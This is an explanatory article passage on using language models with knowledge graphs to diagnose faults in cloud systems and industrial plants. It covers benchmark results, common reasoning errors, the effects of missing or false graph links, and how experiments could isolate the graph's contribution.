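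Checking path validity is still useful because it exposes invented connections, but it would be a poor way to filter diagnoses. Qwen 3 identified the right fault location and type in 36% of GAIA cases but gave a valid path in only 29%, so in at least 7% of cases it named the right fault without any valid path. Rejecting every answer without a valid path would have discarded those correct diagnoses while keeping many of Llama 3.3's wrong ones.

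### Sixteen ways to reason badly

To find out why the diagnoses failed, Riddell and colleagues read 170 runs and sorted the errors into 16 types. Some are procedural, such as treating an imagined tool result as real. Others are specific to diagnosis, such as blaming a service for an error it reported in another service. The rest are general reasoning errors, such as citing a nonexistent alert or naming a cause that came after its effect.

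GPT-5, which was not among the models under test, then labelled 3,073 runs. Its prompt included definitions of each error, examples, and an instruction to quote the run as evidence. Two of the researchers applied the same definitions to 30 of these runs, and the reported agreement was 0.92, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. That is high, but 30 runs are only about 1% of those GPT-5 labelled.

Four errors predicted wrong answers most strongly. The examples in the table are invented and use the small installation.

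| Error | Example |
|---|---|
| Anchoring | The model decides early that the pump has failed and never considers the supply |
| Stalled repetition | It announces again and again that it will check the valve, and makes no progress |
| Arbitrary choice of evidence | It explains the low tank level and ignores the stopped fan |
| Failure to update | A reading shows that the pump is running, but the final answer still blames the supply |

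Riddell and colleagues compared accuracy in runs with and without each error:

risk difference = P(correct | error present) − P(correct | error absent)

relative risk = P(correct | error present) / P(correct | error absent)

If a model were right in 40% of runs without anchoring and 20% of runs with it, the risk difference would be −20 percentage points and the relative risk 0.5. For each of the four errors, the actual risk difference was −15 points or lower, and a correct answer was at least 45% less likely in runs with the error than in runs without it.

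These are associations, so eliminating an error would not necessarily recover the lost accuracy. For example, a difficult fault may cause both stalled repetition and a wrong answer. The average run also contained about five of the 16 error types, which makes their effects hard to separate. Some error types were even associated with better results. Runs with weak evidence did slightly better, probably because the task required three hypotheses. A model that was confident of its first answer still had to give two more, and the judge marked those as poorly supported.

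None of the four errors in the table is about how components are connected, so a better graph would not prevent a model from ignoring the stopped fan. Software that traces both symptoms and compares the candidate causes would prevent this error, because it always uses the evidence from both.

### Less evidence, better answers

Riddell and colleagues also withheld one kind of alert at a time. Without metric alerts, location accuracy typically fell by 7 to 15 percentage points. Without log alerts, type accuracy fell by up to 13 points. But removing trace alerts often helped, raising path validity by up to 28 points and hypothesis accuracy by up to about 7.

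Trace alerts, which record calls between services, were numerous and noisy. When the prompt included them, models focused on the calls and neglected other links in the graph, such as which programs shared a host. A plant assistant could similarly overlook a shared power supply if it received hundreds of alarms from one control loop, though nobody has tested this.

Several models found more valid paths when the graph was formatted as a bulleted list instead of JSON, and Command R+ gained over 15 points. But the list did not consistently improve location or type accuracy, which is further evidence that reading a graph correctly and diagnosing a fault are separate skills.

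### What the study cannot show about the graph

Every workflow gave the model access to the graph, so the study does not measure the graph's effect. The closest it comes to a run without the graph was unplanned, when the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3 used the graph tools in only 23.4% of its stepwise runs. On GAIA, this model got the location and type right in 29% of stepwise cases, against 34% when the whole graph was in its prompt. On OpenRCA, it did better stepwise, with 8.3% against 4.1%. The model thus did about as well when it seldom used the graph tools as when it had the whole graph in its prompt, but the workflows also differed in other ways.

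Each case also had a single fault, whereas real incidents can overlap. The GAIA set contains some time-shifted copies of rare faults, so its 152 cases are not all distinct. The models tested were small and medium-sized and are well behind those of late 2026, so their low scores do not measure the limits of language models in general.

### Newer models find the service more often than the path

Scores on OpenRCA have risen, but the benchmark remains difficult. LLM Stats, a site that collects benchmark scores, lists 34.9% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. *DataTrace* (2026), a November paper on faults in data systems, notes that even strong models solve well under half of the cases. The original OpenRCA supplies about 2 GB of raw telemetry for each half-hour window and can require the model to identify the component, the reason and the time of onset to within a minute. Riddell and colleagues'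 version is easier in one respect, because it starts from finished alerts.

A related test, described in Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, uses recorded incidents in Kubernetes, software that runs programs across many computers. The agent can inspect alerts, events, traces and the topology, which describes how the system is connected. In May 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.7 led with 47%. Much better models with a map of the system therefore still failed on more than half of the incidents.

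Scores are much higher when the only task is to name the faulty service. In *Beyond Fault Localization*, Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested nine agent designs on 500 faults in a train-ticket booking system. The best combination, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in a general research agent, named a correct service first in 90.0% of cases. The same agent with a version of Qwen 3.5 reached 79.2%.

Lu and colleagues also worked out the path that each fault really took, using the record of the injected fault and the telemetry, and had reviewers check it. This is a much stricter standard than a valid path. They scored the links in the model's path as follows:

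Edge F1 = 2 × matching links / (links in the model's path + links in the true path)

Suppose a failed supply lowers the tank level along the path E1 → P1 → V1 → T1 → L1, which has four links. If a model leaves out the valve and reports E1 → P1 → T1 → L1, two of its three links are correct, and its Edge F1 is 4/7, or 0.57. The same formula applied to components gives 0.89, because the model missed only one of five.

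Even when the agents named the right service, none averaged more than 0.67 on Edge F1. Claude averaged 0.67 and Qwen 0.66, so the stronger model, which found more root causes, explained the spread of the fault little better. In a plant, a technician who knows the right component but has the wrong path may repair a pump and leave a damaged valve further along.

In *OpenRCA 2.0*, Fang, Yang and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap across 11 leading models and 500 cases. The models named at least one correct service in 76.0% of cases, but connected it to the symptom by a verified path in only 61.5%. They identified the exact set of root causes in 20.7%. Scores on cloud tests can therefore range from poor to good depending on which of these results researchers measure.

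Longer chains remain harder for some models. When Lu and colleagues' best general agent used Qwen, its accuracy fell from 85.5% for faults two links from the alarm to 57.1% for faults five links away. With Claude, it fell only from 88.2% to 85.7%. If stronger models can follow long chains through telemetry alone, a graph may add less for them in software. A plant has fewer measurements along the chain, so this may not hold there.

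The newer models also make errors similar to those of the older ones. Lu and colleagues examined 154 wrong diagnoses and found that Claude's most common error, present in 86% of its 50 failures, was misreading which side of a call a measurement described. For example, a checkout service may log errors because the payment service rejects its requests, and the model blames checkout. In 54% of Claude's failures and 68.3% of Qwen's, the agent claimed that a fault had spread along a link without testing it. A prototype that added checks against such errors raised accuracy by 3.5 to 35.1 percentage points on two other benchmarks. Checking the steps of a diagnosis can evidently improve accuracy without any change to the graph.

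### Comparisons that involve more than the graph

Several studies that appear to compare systems with and without a graph also differ in other parts of the design. In Lu and colleagues' study, two designs that use graphs to constrain the search reached 48.2% and 53.4%, while three general agents with the same Qwen model reached 77.6 to 79.6%. This does not show that graphs make diagnosis worse, because the systems also differed in how they could investigate. One graph-based design could make only three retrieval steps, and the other examined each part of a trace in isolation. The general agents could keep querying the telemetry as new evidence appeared.

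*PropLLM* (2026), which diagnoses faults in communication networks, provides some evidence that a graph does help. It uses the network's topology and templates of past faults, and it located the root cause of 74.8% of Wi-Fi faults, more than another multi-step language-model system did. But the two systems also differ in other ways, so the improvement can't be attributed to the graph alone.

Like Root-KGD, *KGroot* (Wang, Qi and Wu, 2024) uses graphs for matching without a language model. It builds a graph of events, such as a memory warning followed by a failed start, for each known type of fault. When a new fault occurs, the software builds a graph of the current events, and a neural network finds the most similar known graphs. The true cause was among the top three in 93.5% of cases. KGroot relies on faults that recur, so it has the same weakness with new causes as the machine-tool system.

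The clearest evidence that added knowledge improves diagnosis comes from a test of rules written in a text file. In *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?*, Gopal and Krishnan (2026) gave GPT-5.2 the same extracted evidence in every run and changed only the instructions and knowledge that accompanied it. The rules describe which measurement patterns distinguish one fault from another. A language model derived them from diagnoses of one copy of a web shop, with the correct answers available, and the researchers then tested them on a second copy with different running components.

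| Rules in the prompt | Fully correct cases on the second copy |
|---|---|
| None | 14.10% |
| Written from fault and measurement names only | 19.23% |
| Written with a coding assistant from example faults | 24.36% |
| Derived from diagnoses of the first copy | 35.90% |

The gain amounts to 17 more cases out of 78. As in Kim's test on damaged bearings, the useful facts linked evidence to causes. A causal link in a knowledge graph could store the same kind of rule, but a topology link could not. The test does not show whether a graph would be better than a text file. The two shops were also almost identical, so the rules might transfer less well between different plants.

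Gopal and Krishnan also removed a prescribed five-step reasoning procedure from the prompt. The number of correct cases then rose from 11 to 22, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Fixed plans worked well for retrieving control logic in the gas power plants, but that task differs from prescribing how a model should weigh evidence.

### Causely's test with and without causal knowledge

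In *Causely*, Dalal, Sara and colleagues (2026) tested software that maintains a model of a cloud system and makes it available to AI agents. The researchers all work for Causely, the company that sells the software. They ran four agents, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, on a demonstration shop with 24 microservices. Each agent answered the same nine questions with and without access to Causely, using the same model and prompts, for a total of 72 runs. Six questions concerned a defect in the payment service, and three concerned the same shop when nothing was wrong.

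The company's headline figure is that root-cause accuracy rose from 75% to 100%. Each condition had 12 runs on root-cause questions, so correct answers rose from 9 to 12. If access to Causely made no difference, all three wrong answers would still fall in the group without it about 11% of the time. Across all the questions, the published scores imply 29 correct answers out of 36 without Causely and 35 with it.

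The savings in effort were larger. During the fault, agents with Causely took 63% less time on average, used 60% fewer tokens and made 78% fewer tool calls. They also raised fewer false alarms when the shop was healthy. Without Causely, Codex reported an incident that didn't exist and blamed it on a restart 74 minutes earlier. An explicit result of "no active root cause" gives an agent a reason to stop looking, and many plant assistants could benefit from one too.

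The test does not isolate a dependency graph, because Causely computes the likely root cause before the agent asks. It combines a map of the system with a library of causes and symptoms, then selects the cause with the highest value of

P(cause) × P(symptom 1 | cause) × P(symptom 2 | cause) × …

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the supply in the small installation fails 1% of the time and then produces each of the two symptoms with probability 0.9. Its value is 0.01 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.0081. If the pump fails 3% of the time, lowers the tank level with probability 0.9, and coincides with a stopped fan with probability 0.01, its value is 0.03 × 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.00027. The supply is 30 times as likely to be the cause, so the agent can simply report it.

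The experiment therefore supports leaving the tracing to ordinary software, at least for one defect in a small system. It would have been better evidence about graphs if a third group of agents had received only the map of connections. Dalal and colleagues acknowledge that they tested one class of fault and report no confidence intervals.

### Microsoft's graph of past investigations

Microsoft uses a knowledge graph to diagnose incidents in its cloud databases. *SuperDRI* (Zhu, Cahoon and colleagues, 2026) describes the graph, which has over 10,000 nodes and was built by language-model agents from more than 1,300 incident records. The graph mainly stores how engineers investigated problems. Each link records that one problem causes another, that an action resolves a problem, or that one action leads to the next. Most actions are database queries that check a particular measurement.

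When an incident occurs, an agent retrieves the part of the graph that resembles it and selects the most promising checks. Another agent writes and runs the read-only queries. If no stored action fits, the search moves to a different part of the graph. Engineers can also correct the graph, and later investigations use the correction.

On 61 incidents kept out of the graph, SuperDRI reached a mitigation in more than 90% of cases. On average, 2.39 of its actions per incident matched those of the experts. This is a good result on real incidents, but an agent can sometimes mitigate an incident without diagnosing it, for example by restarting a service. The score also doesn't show how often the same agent would have succeeded with the old incident records as searchable text instead of the graph, which Microsoft could test on the same 61 incidents.

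Even a well-run comparison of that kind would answer the question only for the system tested. Hu, Liu and Fu (2026), in *Pooled Leaderboards Hide System-Specific Winners*, examined three public benchmarks covering 11 systems and warned against choosing a diagnostic method by its average score, because the best method overall may not be the best for a particular system. A plant operator would need to run the test on the plant's own faults, with and without the graph.

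## What happens when the graph is incomplete, wrong or out of date

The models in Riddell and colleagues' cloud experiments made mistakes even though the graph was correct. In a plant, the graph itself will usually contain errors too. Engineers forget to record a cable, software misreads a document, or an electrician rewires a pump and nobody updates the records.

### One missing link and one false link

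In the small installation, the failure of supply E1 stops both pump P1 and fan F1, and the tank's level sensor L1 reads low. With the full graph, E1 is the only candidate that explains both symptoms. Deleting the triple "E1 powers P1" changes the result:

C(L1) ∩ C(F1) = {L1, T1, V1, P1} ∩ {F1, E1} = ∅

No component in the graph can now explain both symptoms, so a system that relies on the graph reports two separate faults. A technician who believes the report may remove a healthy pump.

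A false link causes the opposite error. Suppose P1 really runs on another supply, E2, and valve V1 sticks closed on the same morning that the fan's motor burns out. With a correct graph, the two sets of candidates have nothing in common, which is right because there are two faults. If the graph also contains the false triple "E1 powers P1", the result is

C(L1) ∩ C(F1) = {L1, T1, V1, P1, E2, E1} ∩ {F1, E1} = {E1}

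The system now merges two faults into one and identifies a working supply as the cause. This mistake is fairly easy to discover, because a voltage measurement at E1 rules out the supply. The missing link is harder to discover, because it removes the true cause of the low level from the list of candidates, so nothing prompts the technician to check whether the pump has power.

### Deleting facts on purpose

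The controlled deletion experiments come from general question answering, not from machinery. In *Evaluating Knowledge Graph Based Retrieval Augmented Generation Methods under Knowledge Incompleteness*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025) deleted triples from Freebase, a graph of 126 million facts about people, places and similar subjects, and tested three systems that answer questions from it. In some runs they deleted 5, 10 or 20% of the triples at random. In others they deleted, for each question, a single triple from one of the shortest paths between the question's subject and the answer. The table shows accuracy on one of their two question sets.

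| System | Full graph | 20% of triples deleted | One link deleted from one path | No graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoG | 76.8% | 72.2% | 65.4% | 50.5% |
| ToG | 44.2% | 41.6% | 38.3% | 34.6% |
| G-Retriever | 53.4% | 50.9% | 49.4% | 29.7% |

Losing a fifth of the graph lowered performance by about 3 to 5 percentage points, while losing one relevant triple lowered it by 4 to 11, but performance was still better with the incomplete graphs than with no graph.

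The random deletions did little harm partly because they usually spared the facts a question needed, and partly because Freebase often contains a second route to the answer. An industrial graph may have no second route. The small installation has five triples, so deleting 20% removes one, and losing any one of them breaks the diagnosis. *Debate over Mixed-knowledge* also criticises random deletion, because gaps in real graphs are irregular and unpredictable. In a plant, the gaps would probably cluster in places such as a line that a contractor added without handing over the drawings.

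The position of a missing link matters too. *MissDiag* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 systems on 1,050 general questions and deleted up to about 30% of the small graph supplied with each question. Deleting links at or near the answer lowered F1 by 10.3 to 21.3 points, compared with 1.9 to 12.1 points for random deletion. Deleting links around the question's subject lowered F1 by at most 4.2 points and sometimes improved the results, perhaps because it left fewer distracting facts.

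In a diagnosis, the answer is the root cause, so an engineer with limited time could start by checking the links around power supplies, compressed-air lines and other equipment that many components share. Some designs still need the links near the symptom. Many of the tested models received the whole small graph in the prompt and could sometimes do without the first link, but software that traces backwards from L1 cannot continue if the link "L1 measures T1" is missing.

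### Inferring the missing fact

Zhou and colleagues' first study did not ensure that every deleted fact could be inferred from the remaining facts. *What Breaks Knowledge Graph based RAG?* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter test, deleting only facts that other facts in the graph imply. For example, if one man is a child's father and another is the child's uncle, the two men are probably brothers. The study also replaced names with random numbers so that a model could not answer from memory.

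Generate-on-Graph, one of the systems, uses a language model to supply missing triples. After about 10% of the triples were deleted from a graph of family relations, the share of questions for which it gave at least one correct answer fell from 60% to 58%. Many questions had several correct answers, however, and the share of successes that included the answer from the deleted triple fell from 96% to 28%. Multiplying the two shares shows that the system found this answer for 58% of all questions with the complete graph and 16% without the triple. On a larger graph of general facts, deleting about 3% of the triples lowered this combined figure from 26% to 5%.

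A diagnostic score could hide the same problem. If a symptom has five causes and the graph is missing the link to one of them, the system will still return plausible causes and may score well overall, but it will fail whenever that cause is responsible.

The models could usually make the required inference. When Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-4o the relevant facts and the rule connecting them, it answered 90 to 94% of questions correctly. Across the tested systems, about 70% of failures occurred because the search retrieved no path that supported the right answer. In the other 30%, the model had such a path but still answered wrongly. Most of these systems ran on models that are now old. Newer models would probably reason better, but they would still need the search to find the facts.

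Less can be inferred from a plant's wiring. Nothing else in the small graph implies that E1 powers P1. An engineer might suspect a common supply because the pump and the fan stopped in the same second, but that evidence comes from sensor records.

### Falling back on memory, or declining to answer

The systems in the same study scored higher with real names than with random numbers, which suggests that the language models were using what they had learned in training. That knowledge helps them answer questions about celebrities, but not about the wiring of a particular factory.

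When the graph is incomplete, searching other records is safer than relying on the model's memory. *Plan Then Retrieve* (2025) describes a system that searched the web more often as its graph became less complete. The system outperformed Generate-on-Graph, which relied on the model's memory, at every level of completeness tested. A plant assistant could search drawings and work orders in the same way.

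The model could also respond that the records are insufficient. The deletion studies scored answers, not refusals, so they don't show how often a model would have done this. *IRB* (2026) tested refusals using text retrieval and questions with false premises. Even when models had the knowledge to recognise a false premise, retrieved passages seemed to make them more likely to answer. Plainly irrelevant passages did less harm, because the models didn't use them and relied on their own knowledge instead. If this also holds for graphs, records about a similar pump would do more harm than records about something unrelated.

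### When the graph contradicts another source

A model may receive a false triple together with a manual that gives the right fact. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Knowledge Conflicts for Faithful LLM Reasoning*, tested conflicts between triples and text on 802 general questions, each answerable from either source alone. They replaced the answer in one source with a plausible wrong one and left the other source correct. The prompt warned that the evidence might conflict. The table gives the share of questions for which a model returned exactly the right set of answers.

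| Model | Both sources correct | False triples, correct text | Correct triples, false text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 87.3% | 32.1% | 51.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 86.4% | 30.3% | 53.4% |
| o3-mini | 86.9% | 38.0% | 52.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 76.3% | 7.6% | 52.4% |

In this test, false triples lowered the score of each of the 12 models by 32 to 69 percentage points, more than false text did. Zhao and colleagues conclude that models tend to favour short, explicit triples. However, the drop does not measure how often a model accepted the false value, because answers that listed both the right and the wrong value also counted as incorrect.

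Asking for step-by-step reasoning helped 11 of the 12 models when the triples were false. But it made some weaker models more vulnerable to false text, because they treated longer, more detailed passages as more reliable. Another method had the model explain every candidate answer before choosing one. It raised GPT-4o's score from 32.7% to 43.1% with false triples but lowered it from 46.6% to 41.9% with false text. Neither method gives the model any information about which source is right. In a plant, the date and origin of each record would be more useful.

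A correct graph can also conflict with what the model learned in training. Suppose most valves of a certain type close when they lose air pressure, but the graph correctly records that V1 opens. *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) tested conflicts of this kind, partly by changing single links in a toy graph. Models often ignored the new fact and answered from their training, which in V1's case would lead a technician to look for a closed valve when the valve is open. Models also sometimes relied so heavily on the new fact that they neglected relevant knowledge of their own. Simple fine-tuning brought limited improvement.

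### Matching a symptom to the wrong component

Before retrieving facts, software must match the words in a question to entities in the graph. If it picks the wrong entity, the answer can be wrong even when the graph is correct and the citations are accurate.

*G2CP* (Ben Khaled and Monticolo, 2026) describes a maintenance system in which a language model extracts the equipment and symptoms from a question. The software represents each extracted phrase as a list of numbers, finds the most similar entity in the graph and accepts the match if the similarity exceeds 0.85. After that, the system's programs exchange exact graph operations instead of sentences.

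Suppose a technician writes "the feed pump has stopped", meaning P1. If the phrase's similarity score is 0.89 for P1 and 0.91 for P2, a pump on another tank, the search starts at P2. The graph correctly records that E3 powers P2, so the model suggests a failure of E3 and cites that link. Checking the answer against the graph would not reveal the mistake. Ben Khaled and Monticolo argue that anyone can replay the recorded operations and expose a claim that the graph does not support. This helps guard against invented links, but the replay would also start from P2.

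The threshold can cause a less visible error. If "the fan's dead" has a similarity of only 0.80 to the stopped fan, the software drops that symptom and traces the low tank alone. It then returns five candidates instead of one, and the answer may not include a warning that the system ignored half the evidence. A lower threshold would keep more symptoms but accept more wrong matches. Asking the user to choose, as Fu and Gabriel's assistant does when block names repeat, is slower but avoids guessing.

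Few measured error rates exist for this step in industry. In Ben Khaled and Monticolo's 500 synthetic scenarios, accuracy fell from 90% to 82% when the messages between programs no longer contained explicit entity identifiers. Their system also correctly diagnosed 18 of 21 real cases from a maker of hydraulic equipment and a car-parts supplier. One of the three failures occurred because the description "intermittent noise" was too vague to match reliably. That puts the rate of this kind of failure at about 5%, with a 95% confidence interval from almost zero to 24%. The true rate may be higher than the sample suggests, because the researchers excluded four cases on which the technicians could not agree.

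Matching errors can also enter the graph during construction. If a wiring list refers to "the feed pump" and a pipe drawing to "P1", the graph may contain two entities for one machine. The supply then connects to one and the valve to the other, so the path between them breaks even though no fact is missing. *Less is More* (2025) argues that if software never merges duplicates across documents, graph retrieval is no better than ordinary text retrieval, because nothing connects the facts from different documents. Software can also merge entities that should stay separate, such as pumps P1 and P11, and every link of one pump then becomes a false link of the other.

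### When equipment changes and the graph does not

The other two failures in Ben Khaled and Monticolo's real cases involved facts missing from the graph. One was a kind of failure that nobody had seen before, and the other involved a modified component, which no graph of the standard equipment would include.

A modification often leaves the graph with both a false link and a missing one. Suppose an electrician moves pump P1 from supply E1 to E2, but the graph still contains "E1 powers P1". If E2 later fails, the pump stops and the tank runs low, but the fan on E1 keeps running. The trace returns L1, T1, V1, P1 and E1. The running fan makes E1 unlikely, which leaves four healthy components as candidates.

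Small changes add up quickly because a diagnosis needs several links to be right at once. If a share a of the links becomes outdated each year, and the changes are independent, the chance that all k links in a diagnosis are still correct after t years is

(1 − a)^(kt)

If 2% of links became incorrect each year (an invented rate), about 90% would still be correct after five years. The diagnosis in the small installation uses five links, and the chance that all five are still correct after five years is 0.98²⁵, or about 60%.

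Fu and Gabriel avoid this problem for control logic by rebuilding the graph from a new export after each change. Cables and pipes rarely have an equivalent export, so someone has to report changes to them. Bonifati and colleagues list search index maintenance alongside graph repair as a stage in running such systems. If a team adds a new pump to the graph but not to the index that matches names, the system may match a question about it to the most similar old pump.

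### What validation and repair can find

Software can test a graph against rules before anyone uses it. A type check rejects relations that the ontology forbids. Engineers can add stricter rules, such as "every pump has exactly one supply". The table uses invented errors to show what each kind of check would catch.

| Error in the graph | Type check | One-supply rule |
|---|---|---|
| A sensor feeds a tank | Found | Missed |
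| P1 has no supply | Missed | Found |
| P1 has both its old supply and its new one | Missed | Found |
| P1 has only its old supply | Missed | Missed |

The one-supply rule would have caught the deleted link at the start of this section's example, but it would also raise a false alarm for any pump with a backup supply. Neither rule catches the last error, because the outdated graph is consistent; only comparing the graph with the plant can reveal it. Consistency checks have the same limit when a language model extracts the wrong logic gate, as in the nuclear feedwater system.

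Expert review can find entries that are well formed but wrong. Three technicians checked Ben Khaled and Monticolo's synthetic graph, which has 1,247 entities and 3,892 links. They corrected 127 errors and added 89 missing links. It is unknown how many errors and missing links they overlooked, and a reviewer who doesn't know about an undocumented cable will not notice that it is missing from the graph.

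*Less is More* automates part of the review by having a language model score each triple's reliability and deleting triples that score below a threshold. This could remove an implausible triple such as "the tank powers the sensor", but it would help little in choosing between "E1 powers P1" and "E2 powers P1", which are equally plausible to a model without information about the wiring.

Other methods go back to the source text. *How to Mitigate Information Loss in Knowledge Graphs for GraphRAG* (2025) restores context that extraction discarded and adds missing facts when questions reveal a gap. The context could be essential, for instance if a manual states that E1 powers P1 only while a switch is in its normal position. *Don't Worry About Quality* (2026), which tests retrieval on graphs with missing links, also searches the text. Neither method can recover a fact that no document contains.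 Repair prompted by questions also depends on someone noticing the gap, but a report that lists two separate faults because the link between them is missing looks complete.

A language model can fill some gaps from its general knowledge. *Knowledge Graphs as the Missing Data Layer for LLM-Based Industrial Asset Operations* (2026) reports an industrial test on ten equipment types that were missing from a graph. A model added 106 failure modes for this equipment, and another language model judged that the results met the benchmark's standard in 81.8% of 88 scenarios. The errors were mostly omissions rather than inventions. Each added entry is labelled with the model as its source, so an engineer can treat it with more caution than a recorded fact.

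This works because electric motors fail in similar ways everywhere, but the model could only guess at the missing link between E1 and P1. *Explore-over-Graph* (2026) warns that triples generated by a model may be outdated or incorrect, and instead has the model choose from a prepared set of candidates. *When Correct Edges Cannot Be Verified* (2026) measures separately whether an added link is correct and whether any source passage supports it. The second measure is more practical for a plant, because nobody knows in advance which additions are correct.

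Ben Khaled and Monticolo's system can also propose new links from maintenance history. If a temperature anomaly occurred within 48 hours of a part's failure in 15 of 20 cases, it proposes a link with a confidence of 0.75. Software checks the types and permitted relations before it changes the graph, records the source and keeps earlier versions so that engineers can undo the change. These steps don't test whether the two events are related. If the anomaly occurs in 70% of all 48-hour periods anyway, chance alone would produce about 14 matches in 20 cases. Comparing periods with and without a failure would expose such a coincidence before it became a link. Otherwise, the false link could influence later diagnoses, as with the machine-tool system's unreported mistakes.

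## What the reported accuracy gains measure

Errors in a knowledge graph can harm a diagnosis only to the extent that the diagnosis relies on the graph, and most published scores do not measure that reliance. A system with a graph may score well even if its language model would have found most of the answers without it.

The University of Twente's review of 37 studies gives the broadest view of this research. In its highlights, Razaq and colleagues date the studies from 2017 to 2025 and name PRISMA as their guideline, which asks reviewers to report how they searched and why they excluded studies. According to *How can the integration of AI large language models and knowledge graph*, research concentrates on rotating machinery, steel manufacturing and CNC machine tools, and support for languages other than English and Chinese has large gaps. Many systems also don't let engineers follow the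 reasoning behind a diagnosis.

The highest accuracy in the highlights is 96.5%, for fault identification, but a maximum over many different tests does not show how much a graph improved accuracy in any of them. The review calls for better evaluation, such as BERTScore, which compares the meaning of the words in an answer with those in a reference answer. BERTScore penalizes different phrasing less than exact word matching does, but an answer can be close in meaning to the reference and still name the wrong part.

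### Similar percentages for different quantities

In their survey of earlier work, Ouarrad and colleagues list three scores that look comparable. The first is for LLM-FDQA, which answers questions about machine-tool faults. The second is for a system for train bogies (the wheel assemblies under a carriage), and the third is for To-FD-EKG, which works with wind-turbine maintenance logs. *A knowledge-graph enhanced large language model-based fault diagnostic reasoning and maintenance decision* (2025) presents a fourth system, FDRKG-LLM, for mechanical equipment. A fifth, from *Ontology-Grounded Large Language Models for Reliable Querying of Wind Turbine Inspection Knowledge*, turns questions about gearbox inspections into database queries. In the table, a dash marks a detail missing from the published summaries.

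| System | Test data | Test size | Reported result | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-FDQA | Real machine-tool data | – | 94.04% diagnostic accuracy | – |
| Train bogies | – | – | 92.67% attribution consistency | – |
| To-FD-EKG | Wind-turbine maintenance logs | – | 82.3% average cosine similarity | – |
| FDRKG-LLM | Fault database built by the researchers | – | Better than the other systems | Existing retrieval systems |
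| Gearbox queries | Real inspection reports | 50 questions | 96% of queries ran successfully | – |

Only the machine-tool figure is described as diagnostic accuracy. LLM-FDQA also matched the words in a question to the right graph entity in 96.1% of cases. If both figures come from the same questions, and every failed match led to a wrong diagnosis, failed matches would account for about two thirds of the wrong diagnoses, and better matching would help more than better reasoning.

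Ouarrad and colleagues do not define attribution consistency. The name suggests agreement between the causes a system gives and some reference, which could be an expert's finding or the retrieved record. Agreement with the record would be closer to a measure of faithfulness, and a wrong diagnosis can still be faithful to the record. The gearbox figure is an even less direct measure of diagnostic accuracy, since a query about the wrong gearbox can run without an error.

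Cosine similarity, as used here, compares the text of an answer with the text of a reference, so it can differ widely from correctness. In *SuSi-RAG*, a study at Bosch, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) measured similarity and correctness for two assistants that answer maintenance questions about production stations. The text-retrieval assistant had an average similarity of 73.2% to the experts' answers, but an expert gave it only 44.9% of the available marks for correctness. The graph-based assistant scored 10 points higher for similarity (83.2%) and 39 points higher for correctness (84.1%). The wind-turbine score of 82.3% could therefore belong to a good system or a poor one, especially as similarity values also depend on the software that converts the text to numbers.

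### Five runs that would isolate the graph

Researchers need five runs on the same faults with the same language model to attribute an accuracy gain to the knowledge graph. The scores in this table are invented.

| Run | Invented score | Distance from the complete system |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 50% | 30 points |
| Model with the same knowledge as plain text | 77% | 3 points |
| Graph method alone | 72% | 8 points |
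| Graph and model together (complete system) | 80% | – |
| Graph and model, with the graph deliberately altered | 58% | 22 points |

A paper that compared the complete system only with the unaided model could accurately report a 30-point gain. The plain-text run shows that 27 of those points came from giving the model the knowledge in any form, and only 3 from storing it as a graph.

The complete system offers a gain of 30 points to a plant whose assistant has no access to the plant's records, and 3 points to one whose assistant can already search the manuals and work orders equally well. Getting those 3 points requires building and maintaining a graph.

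Researchers can compare a graph system with "the same knowledge as plain text" in two ways. They can give the model the original documents, which tests the whole effort of building the graph, including any corrections experts made. Or they can write every triple as a sentence, such as "E1 powers P1", which tests only whether the graph format and graph search help. Both versions need the same prompt-length limit, re-ranking of results and final checks as the graph system, because a difference in any of these could produce the gain.

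Testing the graph method alone shows how much the language model adds to it. In the invented scores, the model adds 8 points, but it could also lower the score, for example by overruling a correct ranking. Root-KGD is close to such a graph-only test for chemical faults, although no one has tested a language model with its graph.

In the altered run, researchers change which components the graph's links connect but keep the names, format and number of links. If the score stays near 80%, the model is probably relying on the names or its own memory. A fall to 58% shows that the answers depend on the links, but not that a graph is better than text, because false sentences could mislead the model just as much.

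A 3-point lead in accuracy is also weak evidence that one system is better unless the test set is large. Suppose that in 100 cases the graph system alone is right in 8, the text system alone is right in 5, and both are right or both are wrong in the other 87. If the systems were equally good, chance would produce a split at least as uneven as 8 to 5 more than half the time.

### Bosch's comparison with text retrieval

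Some industrial studies compare a graph with text retrieval. The study at Bosch is the most informative because it also tests the graph system with one part removed.

The system, SuSi-RAG, stores each past maintenance event as a small graph with entries such as the station, the component, the error code and the observed phenomenon. A language model extracts the same entries from a question, and software compares them with every stored event. Codes must match exactly, while descriptions receive a similarity score. Experts set the weights at 0.40 for the phenomenon, 0.15 each for the component and the error code, and 0.10 each for the station, the process and the line. To stop one lucky match from deciding the result, the software then reduces the score of events with few matches:

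adjusted score = raw score / (1 + 1/m − 1/n)

Here m is the number of matching entries and n is the total number of entries in the event. With six entries, an event keeps 55% of its raw score if one entry matches and 86% if three do. A final re-ranking step combines this ranking with two others, one from keyword matching and one from a neural network that processes the question and the record together.

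Zhang and colleagues tested the system on 26 questions from six stations. An expert also marked the answers to 23 of these questions on a scale of 0 to 3, for a maximum total of 69. The marks in the table are calculated from the published percentages.

| System | Right record ranked first | Right record in first three | Expert's marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text retrieval, with re-ranking | 16 of 26 | 24 of 26 | 31 of 69 |
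| SuSi-RAG without re-ranking | 18 of 26 | 25 of 26 | – |
| SuSi-RAG | 25 of 26 | 26 of 26 | 58 of 69 |

SuSi-RAG ranked the right record first for nine questions on which text retrieval failed, and text retrieval never did so where SuSi-RAG failed. If the two systems were equally good, a nine-to-zero split in either direction would occur only about once in 256 tests, so the complete SuSi-RAG system is very probably better.

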